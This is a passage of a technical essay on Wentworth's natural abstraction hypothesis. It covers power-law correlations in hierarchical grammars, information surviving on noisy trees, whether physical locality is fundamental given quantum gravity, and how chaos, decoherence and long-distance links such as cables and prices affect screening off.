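The tree in Lin and Tegmark's grammars explains how power-law correlations can coexist with blankets. The grammar starts with one symbol, replaces it with b new ones, then does the same to each of those, and so on. The reader sees only the last generation. A symbol high in the tree might represent a book's subject, while those below it represent the topics of its chapters and the lowest ones represent the words.

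In the simplest version, every symbol is +1 or −1, b is 2, and each child copies its parent with error probability ε.

1. Each step along a branch multiplies the correlation by 1 − 2ε, as in the chain of coin reports.

2. Two words r places apart typically have their nearest common ancestor about log₂ r generations up. The path between them in the tree has about 2 log₂ r edges.

3. Their correlation is therefore about (1 − 2ε)^(2 log₂ r), which equals r^(2 log₂(1 − 2ε)).

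With ε = 10%, this is r^(−0.64). Words 1,024 places apart have a correlation of about 0.01, compared with about 10⁻⁹⁹ for a simple chain with the same error rate. Correlation decays exponentially with the number of edges in both cases, but the tree connects the words by a much shorter path.

The two words are independent given the symbol at their common ancestor. Adding the higher symbols to the model therefore has the same effect as adding the electromagnetic field to a model of charges. The words alone seem to interact at every distance, but in the full tree each node is linked only to its parent and children. Words that are next to each other on the page can still be far apart in the tree. For example, the path from the last word of one chapter to the first word of the next may run through the top of the tree.

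A tree can also produce power-law correlations without a special temperature, whereas the Ising grid has them only at its critical point. Writers, and language models that imitate them, may therefore not need to be tuned to a critical point. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, tested this with an artificial language of 16 symbols on a tree with ten levels of branching, which gives texts of 1,024 symbols. They calculated the exact probability of each next symbol and then varied the sampling temperature, a setting that makes a generator favour likely symbols more or less strongly. At every temperature they tried, the mutual information fell roughly as a power of distance. The exponent changed, but they saw neither the plateau of a magnetised system nor a clear shift to exponential decay.

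### When the root survives

The symbol at the top of a tree reaches the bottom through many noisy copies. Whether the copies together preserve it depends on how the branching compares with the noise. Mossel, in *Survey*, reviews the answer for the two-valued tree. Some information about the root survives through infinitely many generations if and only if

b(1 − 2ε)² > 1

The sum S of the symbols in generation n shows why this is enough. Write λ = 1 − 2ε.

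1. If the root is +1, each of the bⁿ symbols has the average λⁿ, so S has the average (bλ)ⁿ. If the root is −1, S has minus that average.

2. S also fluctuates, because relatives share errors. Adding up the correlations between all pairs gives the average of S². When bλ² is above 1, it grows at the same rate as (bλ)²ⁿ.

3. The squared correlation between the root and S is the ratio of (bλ)²ⁿ to the average of S². It therefore approaches a positive limit, (bλ² − 1)/((b − 1)λ²).

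For the other direction, each generation multiplies the number of copies by b and the information each copy contains about the root by about λ². On these trees, the information in all the copies together is at most the sum of the information in each. If bλ² is below 1, that sum shrinks to zero. The information also vanishes at exactly bλ² = 1, though proving this takes more care.

With two branches, the condition is that the error rate ε is below ½(1 − 1/√2), or about 14.6%. Suppose that each person in a whispering game errs one time in ten. If each tells one other person, the tenth report holds almost no information about the original coin toss. If each tells two, the squared correlation between the toss and the total of a generation's reports approaches 0.44, so at least 0.31 bits of information about the toss survive however long the game lasts. If each tells ten, the squared correlation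 approaches 0.94. With two listeners each and an error rate of 20%, the million or so reports in the twentieth generation together hold only about 0.001 bits.

The surviving information rises gradually from zero as the error rate drops below the threshold. *Broadcasting on trees near criticality* (Gu, Roozbehani and Polyanskiy, 2020) proves bounds for the two-branch case, which imply that roughly 0.08 to 0.14 bits survive when the error rate is one percentage point below the threshold.

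Extracting the information can require examining the whole final generation. A simple majority vote over all the final symbols works up to the threshold. Biologists who reconstruct ancestors often use parsimony, meaning they choose the history with the fewest changes, which can be done branch by branch. On the two-branch tree, parsimony does no better than guessing in the long run once the error rate reaches 12.5%. Between 12.5% and 14.6%, the data still contain information about the root's value, but parsimony fails to recover it.

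Wentworth's copied strings form a tree of the same shape, with each string as the pattern for two more and an independent error of standard deviation σ at each cut. The average length in generation n has an error variance of

σ²(½ + ¼ + … + 1/2ⁿ) = σ²(1 − 1/2ⁿ)

which never exceeds σ². This example therefore seems to have no threshold, however large σ is. The reason is that a cutting error shifts the length without weakening its link to the original, so λ is 1.

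A threshold appears if the cutter also tends towards some standard length. Suppose that each new string keeps only a fraction λ of its pattern's deviation from the standard, plus the usual error. To estimate the original deviation, an observer divides the average deviation in generation n by λⁿ. The variance of this estimate is

σ² [1/(2λ²) + 1/(2λ²)² + … + 1/(2λ²)ⁿ]

The sum stays finite only if 2λ² is above 1, the same condition as for the two-valued tree, and then approaches σ²/(2λ² − 1). If a cutter removes 10% of the deviation each time, the final error rises to only about 1.27σ. If the cutter removes 30%, all information about the original length is eventually lost, because 2 × 0.7² is 0.98, which is below 1.

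In both trees, successive generations are nested blankets, so the Telephone Theorem applies. Mossel lists several equivalent conditions for information about the root to survive, including a positive limit for the mutual information and a non-trivial tail for the sequence of generations. For the strings, the rescaled average is the quantity that becomes constant from one generation to the next.

The threshold also shows up in the correlations between symbols at the bottom of the tree. When bλ² = 1, the correlation between two of these symbols falls as 1/r, and information about the root survives if the correlation falls more slowly than that. For weak correlations, mutual information is proportional to the square of the correlation, so its threshold is 1/r². The exponents researchers have measured between letters, such as 0.12 and 0.37, are far below 2. If texts came from trees of this kind,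 information from the root would easily reach the words.

### Is the hidden tree real?

Grammar gives sentences a well-studied tree structure, which may be the tree behind the power law. In *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures*, Nakaishi, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) checked the explanation's assumptions on about a million parsed sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, and then on English Wikipedia and Japanese text.

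The explanation requires correlations to fall exponentially with distance in the tree, but in the parse trees they fell as a power law. It also requires the number of words between two nodes to grow exponentially with their distance in the tree. In the newspaper sentences, it grew only as about the 0.72 power of that distance, because English sentences branch mostly to one side and so resemble chains. Finally, the explanation requires a node's label to screen off what is below it from the rest of the sentence. Nakaishi and colleagues fixed the labels of two phrases and found that the phrases' parts still shared information, even when the phrases were far apart in the tree, so parse-tree labels, at least the eleven broad categories in this study, are not blankets.

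This does not rule out a tree structure above the level of the sentence, made of paragraphs, sections and chapters. Nakaishi and colleagues consider that possible, but existing collections of texts annotated with such structure are too small for the same tests.

The growth of information between halves of a text restricts any such tree. Suppose that each node has v possible symbols and two children. Only nodes with words on both sides of a cut can link the two sides, and these form a single line down from the root, with at most log₂ L nodes in a balanced tree. Given their symbols, and the symbol of one child of the lowest, the two sides are independent. Hence

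I(first half; second half) ≤ (log₂ L + 1) log₂ v

From 1,000 words to a million, this ceiling roughly doubles, while a power law with β = 0.6 rises by a factor of 63. A tree with a fixed set of symbols can therefore reproduce the slow decay between single words, but not the growth between halves if that growth continues. A tree whose higher nodes had more possible states could reproduce both, for example if a chapter's node contained its plot and characters as well as its topic.

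Other hidden structures can produce long-range dependence. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a generator whose hidden nodes update at different rates, some very slowly. Its output matches the slow decay of mutual information in natural languages out to 512 steps. Making every node update at every step reduced the long-range information by 18%, so the slow nodes account for only part of it. This kind of generator is close to a tree in the special case where its memories are stacked in layers and each layer changes b times less often than the one below. Lin and Tegmark show that a type of neural network with this structure has nearly the same graph as their grammar.

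*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) attributes the slow improvement in prediction to uncertainty about the grammar, which a reader reduces as the text goes on. The model fits the measured curve equally well over a wide range of settings, so the fit is weak evidence for it. Scheibner and colleagues consider a mean-field picture, in which every passage depends on one hidden variable shared by the whole text, much as every spin in the Curie–Weiss magnet depends on the average. Prediction would then stop improving once a reader had identified the variable. Because prediction was still improving after 10,000 characters, they infer that a text with a known hidden variable would have to be very predictable, with less than half a bit of uncertainty per character.

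The statistics therefore show that some hidden structure would be sufficient, but not which one writers use. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem does not require two minds to use the same graph, so this matters less for natural abstraction than it might seem. If every long stretch of a book reveals its subject, and the subject accounts for what those stretches share, then a reader who models the book as a tree and one who models it as slowly changing moods will both need a variable for the subject.

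Hidden symbols that no single part reveals have no such guarantee, even if the tree is real. In Kühn and Rosenow's main language, each pair of children has exactly one possible parent, so a reader with the whole text can reconstruct every hidden symbol up to the root. But the root depends on both of its children, and each half of the text determines only one of them. A reader with one half may be uncertain about the root, so the root can fail the redundancy condition.

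## Whether locality is basic: the choice of subsystems and quantum gravity

How local a system looks depends on the choice of variables, as with the words of a text or charges with and without their field. Wentworth replied to his critics that the universe's own local structure settles that choice. This works only if the universe does not have many equally local descriptions that divide it into different parts.

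Four magnets in a row show how a change of variables can destroy locality. Physicists call the energy, written in terms of a system's variables, its Hamiltonian. If neighbouring magnets interact with strength J and each magnet also feels an outside field B, the Hamiltonian is

E = −J(s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + s₃s₄) − B(s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄)

Each term involves a single magnet or two neighbours. Now replace s₁ with b₁ = s₁s₂, then s₂ with b₂ = s₂s₃, then s₃ with b₃ = s₃s₄, and keep s₄. The new variables describe the same 16 states with the same energies, but the formula becomes

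E = −J(b₁ + b₂ + b₃) − B(s₄ + b₃s₄ + b₂b₃s₄ + b₁b₂b₃s₄)

The last term joins all four variables, and in a row of n magnets it would join all n. The change of variables also affects which information is redundant. When the row is so cold that all the magnets point the same way, any one of them shows the direction. In the new variables, every b is +1 and only s₄ shows the direction.

Entanglement depends on the division into parts too. The state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2 is entangled if the parts are the two qubits. If the parts are instead the first qubit and whether the two qubits match, the state is a product, because the qubits always match. Bell tests single out the first division, since neither laboratory can measure by itself whether the qubits match.

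### Can the dynamics pick out the parts?

The physicist Jess Riedel, commenting on Chan, Lang and Jenner's critique, noted the same problem in his field, where the way to divide a quantum state into "branches" that behave classically depends on the choice of variables. He and several others take the division of space as given, because spatial locality is "about as fundamental a constraint as you can get in physics". Their definition of a branch must not change when someone redescribes the contents of each patch of space separately, but may change when a redescription mixes patches. Wentworth's reply to his critics uses the same rule.

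Other physicists have tried to derive a system's division into parts instead of assuming it. Without a chosen division, a quantum Hamiltonian is only a list of energies, called its spectrum. Cotler, Penington and Ranard (2017), in *Locality from the Spectrum*, asked whether the spectrum determines the division. They call a Hamiltonian k-local if each of its terms involves at most k parts.

Most lists of energies fit no such Hamiltonian exactly. Ten qubits have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 energies, but a 2-local Hamiltonian for them has only 1 + 30 + 405 = 436 adjustable numbers, so a list picked at random has no chance of matching one. If a local description does exist, Cotler and colleagues argue that it is almost always unique, apart from trivial relabellings. Their proof uses the fact that a polynomial which is non-zero somewhere is non-zero almost everywhere. So if one example has a unique description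 and meets some technical conditions, almost every Hamiltonian of the same kind and size has a unique description too.

They established by computer that almost all 2-local Hamiltonians on ten qubits have at most a finite number of local descriptions. They also generated 1,000 random Hamiltonians for rows of six qubits with identical links and searched for others with the same energies. Every search led back to the original Hamiltonian or a relabelling of it. They expect the result to hold for larger systems but have not proved it.

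The row of magnets illustrates both the rule and its exceptions. If we add a quantum term that flips single magnets, each flip changes at most two neighbouring variables in the new description, so the Hamiltonian is local in both descriptions when B = 0. Physicists call such descriptions dual. When B is nonzero, the Hamiltonian is local only in the original description.

This partly answers the critic who objected that a long series of local changes on overlapping patches adds up to a change that involves everything. Replacing the s variables with the b variables is such a series, since each step involves two neighbours. The critic is right that the result can be a global change, but in general the new Hamiltonian is no longer local, so a preference for locality would rule out the new description. A short series lengthens the edges of the interaction graph only a little, so locality gives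 no sharp way to choose between the two descriptions.

The uniqueness result is limited in two ways. First, a 2-local Hamiltonian can couple every pair of parts, as in the Curie–Weiss magnet, so 2-locality alone does not guarantee a sparse graph or Markov blankets. Second, the proof covers only exact locality. *Quantum mereology and subsystems from the spectrum* (Loizeau and Sels, 2024) reports that 2-local Hamiltonians can reproduce random spectra with an error that shrinks exponentially as the system grows. Approximately local descriptions may therefore be much easier to find than exactly local ones, and so less distinctive.

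In *Quantum Mereology* (2020), Sean Carroll and Ashmeet Singh start from a Hamiltonian and an initial state, rather than the spectrum alone, and look for the split into system and environment that makes the system behave most classically. In a good split, some of the system's observables become entangled with the environment as slowly as possible and stay close to classical paths. According to Loizeau and Sels, Carroll and Singh's calculations are feasible only up to about 30 dimensions, or roughly five qubits. Loizeau and Sels's own method minimises the interaction between two halves and can handle about 20 qubits, though they leave open whether the best split is unique.

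Wentworth's reply has some support, because a world with a local description usually seems to have only one. But this work does not explain why the world should have a local description, and it assumes that the world divides into separate parts, which gravity makes doubtful.

### Why gravity leaves nothing completely hidden

In general relativity, physicists can relabel the points of spacetime freely, and only quantities that do not depend on the labels are physical. "The field at point x" therefore means nothing until x is specified physically. *Quantum gravity observables* (Giddings, 2025) describes one way to do this, in which x is the point reached by leaving a chosen spot on a distant platform at right angles and following the straightest possible path for a set distance. The resulting observable depends on the geometry all along the path, so it is not confined to a single point. Physicists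 call this extra dependence a gravitational dressing, and in flat space a dressing built from the gravitational field alone has to extend to infinity.

The physical reason is that creating a particle adds energy, and by gravity's version of Gauss's law, the total energy inside a region can be measured from the gravitational field far away. Nothing can cancel this field, because gravity has no equivalent of charge screening.

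Giddings quotes Albert Einstein's view that nobody could formulate or test physical laws unless spatially distant things existed independently of one another. Quantum field theory without gravity represents this independence by having observables in separated regions commute. When gravity is included, dressed observables in separated regions generally don't commute.

### Holography of information

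Suvrat Raju and co-authors draw a much stronger conclusion, which they call the holography of information. They claim that in quantum gravity, all the information about the interior of a space is also available near its boundary. Chowdhury and Papadoulaki (2022), in *Recovering information in an asymptotically flat spacetime in quantum gravity*, list the premises for a boundary that is infinitely far away:

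1. Anything in the interior with finite energy leaves a trace at the boundary.
2. Observers can measure the total energy from the gravitational field at the boundary alone.
3. The total energy is never negative in the quantum theory.
4. The vacuum is the state of lowest energy, which is set to zero.

They also describe how observers near the boundary could identify an unknown state ψ of massless particles, given many copies of it. The observers apply an operation U to the fields near them, then measure the total energy. The fraction of runs in which they find zero is |⟨0|U|ψ⟩|², where |0⟩ is the vacuum. Because the vacuum is entangled across space, operations near the boundary can produce any interior state from the vacuum, so the observers can determine ψ completely by repeating the experiment with enough different operations.

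Without gravity, the method fails at the energy measurement, because an operation deep in the interior commutes with everything observers can measure at the boundary. The method also does not send signals faster than light. The total energy is a sum over the whole sky, so observers in every direction have to meet and combine their readings, which takes at least as long as light takes to cross the region.

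*Holography of Information in a Ball of Finite Radius* (Gaddam and H, 2024) extends the claim to the surface of an ordinary ball, for low-energy states and weak gravity. If this is right, each of Wentworth's nested spheres contains all the information about its interior. The spheres could still be blankets, but the summary that survived at a distance would include everything about the interior. As with a star's multipole moments, how much of it an observer could use would depend on noise.

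### How precise the measurements would have to be

Giddings (2021), in *On the questions of asymptotic recoverability of information and subsystems*, tested the claim on a simple case in which a distant observer has to tell which of two kinds of particle, both of mass m, someone has created. To leading order, the gravitational field does not help, since both kinds have the same energy and momentum. A correlation between the total energy and the matter field at distance L does differ between the two kinds, but only by an amount proportional to e^(−mL), in units where ħ and c are 1. For particles as heavy as electrons, that factor is about 10⁻¹¹⁰⁰ at one nanometre, and at one metre it has about a trillion zeros after the decimal point.

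The exponential suppression comes from the mass, so it does not apply to the massless particles that Chowdhury and Papadoulaki consider. But Geng, Jafferis and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Fate of Information Localizability and Holography in Quantum Gravity* that determining a full state by Chowdhury and Papadoulaki's method takes an exponentially large number of measurements, which requires many copies of the system or a very long time.

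Geng and colleagues asked whether observers with a single copy could manage the easier task of detecting a particle before light from it arrives. They worked in anti-de Sitter space, a model universe whose boundary light can reach in a finite time, and found that the observers can do this if the universe is otherwise empty. But in their worked example the measured quantity fluctuates by more than 50 times its average, so the observers learn that something is there and almost nothing about its shape. A more precise measurement disturbs the timing between the boundary and the interior. If the disturbance is large enough, the particle may reach the boundary before the measurement is over.

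Space with things in it, unlike empty space, has features that can be used to locate an observable. Bahiru, Belin and colleagues (2023), in *Holography and Localization of Information in Quantum Gravity*, define observables relative to such features of the state instead of the boundary, much as a person might refer to the spot two metres to the left of a lamp. Acting with such an observable only rearranges energy that is already inside, so the total energy seen from outside need not change. For sufficiently complicated states, the effect on the energy measured at the boundary is exponentially small, too small to appear at any order of the usual approximation. *On Perturbatively Dressed Observables* (2026) also locates observables by physical means, using clocks and rulers that themselves gravitate, and *Observers, local measurements, and topology* (2026) does so with an observer's clock.

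The construction fails in empty space, which has no landmarks. Geng and colleagues note that it also fails with uniform dust or a perfectly spherical shell, because neither fixes a position in every direction. Bahiru and colleagues do not dispute that an observer at the boundary can reconstruct states close to empty space. But they argue that any state containing someone able to do experiments should have enough features to hide information, though they do not expect the hiding to be exact.

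Donnelly and Giddings (2018), in *Gravitational splitting at first order*, show that, at leading order in gravity, information can be placed in a region so that measurements outside detect only ten totals: the energy, three components of momentum, three of angular momentum and three that track the centre of mass. This list closely resembles Wentworth's seven-number summary of a star. In special cases, the statistics of these ten quantities can still hold a lot of information. Donnelly (2018), in *Quantum gravity tomography*, shows how to reconstruct the full quantum state of a single particle from the gravitational field at infinity.

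These results seriously threaten the idea that locality is exact and fundamental, which many quantum gravity physicists had already given up. They barely weaken the argument for abstractions about rooms, gears and stars. Wentworth's argument allows for small errors, and these violations are either extremely small or consist of a few conserved totals, which his theorem would keep anyway.

### Can gravity entangle two masses?

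Physicists may be able to test in a laboratory whether gravity can act as a classical blanket. In 2017 Sougato Bose and collaborators, and separately Chiara Marletto and Vlatko Vedral, proposed putting two tiny masses side by side, each in a superposition of a left and a right position, and letting them interact only through gravity.

1. The joint state starts as an equal mixture of amplitudes for LL, LR, RL and RR. It is a product of separate states, because the amplitudes satisfy LL × RR = LR × RL.

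2. In RL the masses are closest together, at distance d, and their gravitational energy is −Gm²/d. Over a time t, this rotates the phase of that amplitude by φ = Gm²t/(ħd). The other phases change less, and this sketch ignores them.

3. LR × RL now contains a factor e^(iφ) that LL × RR lacks. Unless φ is a multiple of a full turn, the state is no longer a product, so the masses are entangled.

For two masses of 10⁻¹⁴ kg held 0.2 mm apart for one second, φ is about 0.3 radians.

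Both teams argued that entanglement in this experiment would prove that gravity is not classical. If a classical carrier passes between the masses and interacts with only one at a time, then each mass has its own state given the carrier's full history. Someone who doesn't know that history would describe the masses by a probabilistic mixture of such pairs of states, which is by definition not entangled. This is a Markov blanket argument like Wentworth's, because the carrier's history screens off one mass from the other.

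In 2025 Joseph Aziz and Richard Howl published a calculation in *Nature* in which classical gravity produces entanglement. Marletto and Vedral replied that classical gravity cannot do so by local means, and Lajos Diósi also rejected the conclusion. Di Biagio's *The simple reason why classical gravity can entangle* (2025) traces the dispute to two meanings of "local". The 2017 argument requires mediation, meaning that every step involves the carrier and at most one mass, whereas relativity requires only that no signal travels faster than light. Di Biagio finds that Aziz and Howl's calculation does not satisfy the mediation requirement.

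A theory can respect the speed of light without mediation. Wheeler and Feynman's version of electromagnetism, for example, has no field to carry interactions between charges. Even in standard quantum electrodynamics, mediation depends on the choice of variables. One common choice, the Coulomb gauge, includes a direct interaction between distant charges. Gauss's law also ties the field to the matter, so their states are not fully independent, although the argument assumes they are.

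Di Biagio accepts the theorem and concludes that merely detecting entanglement would not rule out every classical theory of gravity. A model of classical gravity named after Diósi and Roger Penrose predicts some entanglement too. He still considers the experiments crucial, because the theories predict different rates of entanglement growth and different amounts of noise. If the measurements matched quantum gravity, no classical description of the field between the two masses could be a complete blanket for them, though a quantum one might. The experiment needs extreme isolation, because a single air molecule bouncing off one of the masses can carry away a record of that mass's position and spoil the superposition.

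## Whether everyday variables obey locality

The natural abstraction hypothesis is mostly about the kinds of variables people usually reason about, such as chairs, temperatures, messages and prices, rather than fields or entangled spins. Screening off could hold among these everyday variables even if the underlying physics is not quite local. It could also fail in a perfectly local world, because two prices can depend closely on each other across an ocean.

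### The pull of one electron

In 1914 the mathematician Émile Borel pointed out that shifting a very distant mass slightly would soon change the paths of gas molecules on Earth. The physicist Michael Berry later made the same point with a single electron at the edge of the visible universe. *Indeterminism and classical mechanics* (Givental, 2026) calls Berry's example famous.

An air molecule is about d = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ m wide and travels roughly l = 10⁻⁷ m between collisions, which takes about t = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ s.

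1. An electron of mass m at distance r = 4.4 × 10²⁶ m pulls everything in a room almost equally, and an equal pull does not affect which molecules meet. Only the difference in its pull on two molecules about to collide matters. This is at most about 2Gml/r³, or 1.4 × 10⁻¹²⁷ m/s².

2. In time t, this difference shifts one molecule relative to the other by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴⁷ m. Dividing by d gives the change in the angle at which they bounce apart, about 10⁻¹³⁷ radians.

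3. The molecule then travels a distance l, so it arrives at its next collision off course by l times the change in angle. The next change in angle is therefore l/d, or roughly 300, times larger.

4. After n collisions the change is about 300ⁿ × 10⁻¹³⁷ radians. It reaches 1 after about 55 collisions, or 11 nanoseconds, and from then on the molecule hits different neighbours.

Published figures are similar. *Superdeterminism Without Conspiracy* (Palmer, 2023) gives about 50 collisions, and *Chaos intro billiard balls GWH* (Hammett) gives about 60, citing a textbook exercise. The number depends only weakly on the size of the disturbance, because the disturbance grows exponentially. Palmer calculates that the flap of a butterfly's wing in the Andromeda galaxy would take about 30 collisions to have the same effect.

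Nearby matter therefore does not screen off the molecules from the rest of the universe. Someone who knew the exact state of every particle within a light-year, but left out the electron, would soon predict the wrong collisions. Including the gravitational field at the walls of the room in the blanket would solve the problem in principle, but only if the field were recorded to more than 100 decimal places.

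For any real observer, however, the paths reveal nothing about the electron. An observer who is even slightly uncertain of where the molecules started expects the same spread of possible paths with or without the electron. Like the effect of one coin toss on the parity of many, the electron's influence can't be detected without the rest of the data. The Telephone Theorem is about information, and the mutual information between the electron and the gas is practically zero even though the electron affects the gas.

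Quantum uncertainty would spoil the prediction first. *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* (2012) uses the same reasoning to calculate how collisions amplify the quantum uncertainty in a ball's position. Each collision multiplies the uncertainty by 1 + 2l/r, where r is now the ball's radius. For a nitrogen molecule in air, the smallest possible uncertainty after one free flight is about √(ħl/mv), where m and v are the molecule's mass and speed. That is 0.7 nanometres, more than twice the molecule's width, so even its next collision is uncertain.

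Pressure barely depends on the paths that individual molecules take. In one millisecond, about 3 × 10²⁰ molecules strike each square centimetre of a wall, and random variation in their number changes the pressure by only about one part in ten billion. The temperature of a sealed, insulated box is just as steady, because collisions conserve energy.

Some large-scale variables are less protected from distant influences. Palmer writes that once the molecules' paths have changed, large-scale weather patterns can change within a couple of weeks. The air pressure over New York on a particular day next month may therefore depend on butterflies in the Andromeda galaxy. But Hammett notes that no butterfly can make it snow in New York in July, though one might move a rainy day from 30 July to 28 July.

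### What chaos erases and what lasts

Wentworth argues that in a chaotic system, any quantity that is not conserved soon behaves as if it were random. *maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* makes the same argument about a gas that behaves like billiard balls. Predicting large-scale quantities that are not conserved requires more and more digits of the starting conditions as time passes, so even a superintelligence would track conserved quantities such as energy and treat the rest statistically.

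Chaos also occurs among things large enough to see. Heninger (2023) shows that uncertainty about the position of a pinball grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. An error the size of an atom becomes as large as a disk in 12 bounces. At that rate, the distant electron would affect the ball only after around 170 bounces, far more than most balls make before they leave play.

But most of the variables people care about are not conserved in the physicist's sense. No law of physics conserves the shape of a chair or the letters on a page. They last because changing them takes energy that random thermal motion hardly ever supplies. A magnetic grain in a computer's hard disk, for example, has two stable directions with an energy barrier ΔE between them. It attempts to flip about 10⁹ times a second and succeeds with probability of about e^(−ΔE/kT), so on average it keeps its direction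 for

10⁻⁹ e^(ΔE/kT) seconds

The grain keeps its direction for an average of half a second if the barrier is 20kT, seven years if it is 40kT and 3.6 billion years if it is 60kT. The direction is effectively conserved for anyone who needs it for less time than that. But somebody chose whether to write a 1 or a 0 there, so a list of conserved quantities derived from the laws of motion would leave the direction out.

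Many systems are not chaotic. Givental points out that in regular motion, such as idealised planetary orbits, a small error in the starting conditions grows only in proportion to time. An observer can therefore still work out much of the early state long afterwards. Chaos explains why little of a gas's history is useful later, but it does not determine what people remember about furniture, planets or documents.

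It is also hard to calculate what chaos will erase. When Wentworth gave up on linear approximations, he wrote that he had not understood "just how central nonlocality is to chaos". He used "nonlocality" to mean that chaos shows only in a system's behaviour as a whole, not to refer to distance in space.

Two rules for updating a number x that starts between 0 and 1 illustrate the difficulty. One doubles x at every step, and the other doubles it and drops the whole-number part. Both double small differences, so they look identical close up. Under plain doubling, someone who measures x after 20 steps to within 0.01 can work out the starting value to within about a hundred-millionth. Under the other rule, the first 20 binary digits of the starting value can't be recovered from the measurement. This is because the second rule sends distant points to the same value, which can be seen only by looking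 at the whole line.

### Why entanglement rarely shows

People do not notice entanglement in everyday matter because its particles constantly become entangled with their surroundings. Suppose a speck of dust is in a superposition of two places and an air molecule bounces off it. The molecule leaves in one of two states, depending on where the speck was. Each collision multiplies the visible interference between the two places by the overlap of the molecule's two possible states. If 1,000 particles each reduce the interference by 1%, only 0.004% of it remains. Physicists call this loss of interference decoherence.

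Air molecules at room temperature have a wavelength of about 0.02 nanometres. If a dust speck is in a superposition of two places much farther apart than that, one collision with a molecule is usually enough to end the superposition. About 10¹⁸ molecules a second hit a speck ten micrometres across, so its superposition lasts around 10⁻¹⁸ seconds. The speck is still entangled with the molecules afterwards, but detecting this would mean collecting the scattered molecules and measuring them together with the speck.

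Sunlight does the same to much larger objects. *Chaos and the semiclassical limit of quantum mechanics* (Berry, 2001) discusses Saturn's moon Hyperion, which tumbles so chaotically that after about 100 days its earlier rotation no longer predicts its current one. If Hyperion were perfectly isolated, quantum mechanics would make its tumbling more regular after about 37 years, because Planck's constant limits how finely the possible states can fold over one another. But this would require interference that a single photon is enough to destroy, and one arrives from the Sun roughly every 10⁻³⁰ seconds.

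Berry concludes that it is misleading to say chaos amplifies quantum uncertainty, since chaos in an isolated quantum system eventually stops. This complicates Wentworth's account of the box of gas, in which collisions amplify quantum uncertainty until only conserved quantities are left. Over long times, the account also needs a steady disturbance from outside the box. A little leakage through the walls therefore helps keep the summary of the gas small, even though it seems to interfere with screening off.

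Decoherence explains why one observer sees no superpositions. A separate result explains why many observers can agree on classical facts. Entanglement is hard to share: if two qubits are maximally entangled with each other, neither can be entangled with anything else. Fernando Brandão, Marco Piani and Paweł Horodecki used this limit in 2015 to show that most small parts of a system's surroundings can contain only classical information about it, and Xiao-Liang Qi and Daniel Ranard later strengthened the result. In outline, for a system with d distinguishable states:

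1. However many parts of the surroundings people measure, their results can provide at most log₂ d bits about the system.

2. Suppose that they measure q parts one after another. The new information from each part, given the earlier results, adds up to at most log₂ d bits. Some part must therefore add no more than (log₂ d)/q bits.

3. Given the earlier results, that part is almost independent of the system. Averaging over those results leaves a probabilistic mixture of nearly separate states, which contains almost no entanglement.

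4. A similar argument covers nearly all the other parts at once. What each reveals about the system is close to what someone could learn from the result of one fixed measurement, the same for all of them.

Qi and Ranard call the few exceptional parts a "quantum Markov blanket", which does not grow as the surroundings get larger. Observers who each see a different small part of the surroundings outside the blanket could not use what they learn about the system to violate Bell's inequality.

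This is close to what natural abstraction needs, but the theorem does not guarantee that each observer learns the full result of the shared measurement, as the redundancy condition requires. One part of the surroundings might reveal the whole result while another reveals none of it. The guarantee is also weak for large systems, because the surroundings must have many more than about d⁶ parts. For ten qubits, d⁶ is already about 10¹⁸, so the theorem applies to a few features of a chair but not to its complete quantum state.

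### Whether an unknown force could matter

An undiscovered long-range force could also link everyday things directly. Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, argues that no such force is strong enough to matter. His "Core Theory" combines the standard model of particle physics with general relativity for weak gravity. Physicists have tested it in accelerators up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts per particle, while everyday processes, even counting the Sun's nuclear reactions, stay below 10⁹.

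New particles could still exist, but any that interacted strongly enough with ordinary matter to affect daily life should have appeared in collisions by now, unless they are very heavy and therefore very rare. Laboratory tests also show that at ranges of a millimetre or more, any new force must be less than a thousandth as strong as gravity, which is negligible between objects the size of people. At one micrometre, a new force could be a billion times stronger than gravity, but that is still only 10⁻²⁷ of the strength of electromagnetism.

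Carroll takes locality as one of the assumptions that lead to a quantum field theory, so the theory's local form is not independent support for the locality premise. Independent support comes from the measured limits on new forces, because those measurements would have revealed a strong unknown link between distant objects whatever theory physicists preferred.

Carroll adds that the positions of the planets at a person's birth have no effect on who that person becomes. Palmer, by contrast, calls the universe "holistic" because nothing can shield gravity, and suggests that the distant electron could affect molecules in an experimenter's brain. If Palmer is right about the molecules, the planets may well have made some difference to every life. This would not support astrology, because nobody could use the planets' positions to predict what difference they made.

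Carroll also says that a theory of atoms and particles does little to explain psychology or economics. A local theory of fields does not imply that people, firms and prices mostly affect their neighbours.

### Cables, markets and written records

In a model whose variables are people and prices, many of the most important edges connect variables thousands of kilometres apart. A light signal in optical fibre takes about 28 milliseconds to get from London to New York, roughly the time sound takes to travel ten metres. A trader in New York may therefore respond to a price in London sooner than to a colleague shouting across the trading floor, and may know nothing about the building next door.

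The physics of the cable is local. The signal passes through every metre of glass, and amplifiers restore its strength along the way, so each cross-section of the cable is part of a Markov blanket. As with starlight, though, almost no information is lost from one blanket to the next. A modern transatlantic cable can carry more than 100 trillion bits a second, so the information relevant on another continent can be as detailed as people choose to make it.

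Written records do the same across time. A student who reads Euclid learns an argument that is about 2,300 years old, and may know almost nothing about the students who read it a century earlier. Some copy of the text existed at every moment in between, so a complete physical description of any of those moments would include it. But a historian's model usually links Euclid directly to the modern reader.

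These links can also produce very small summaries. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the example of tin in 1945. If a mine closes or someone finds a new use for the metal, the price rises and buyers all over the world use less of it, without needing to know why. The price replaces millions of links between buyers and sellers, much as the average magnetisation replaces the links between spins in a mean-field magnet. It is low-dimensional, many people can observe it, and distance plays no part in producing it. It does not completely screen buyers and sellers off from one another, though, since they also read the same news.

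### Counting distance in steps

A defender of the locality premise can reply that distance should be measured in steps on the interaction graph, not in kilometres. Traders in London and New York are then neighbours, and the argument applies to variables many steps apart. Wentworth's theorems use distance in this sense.

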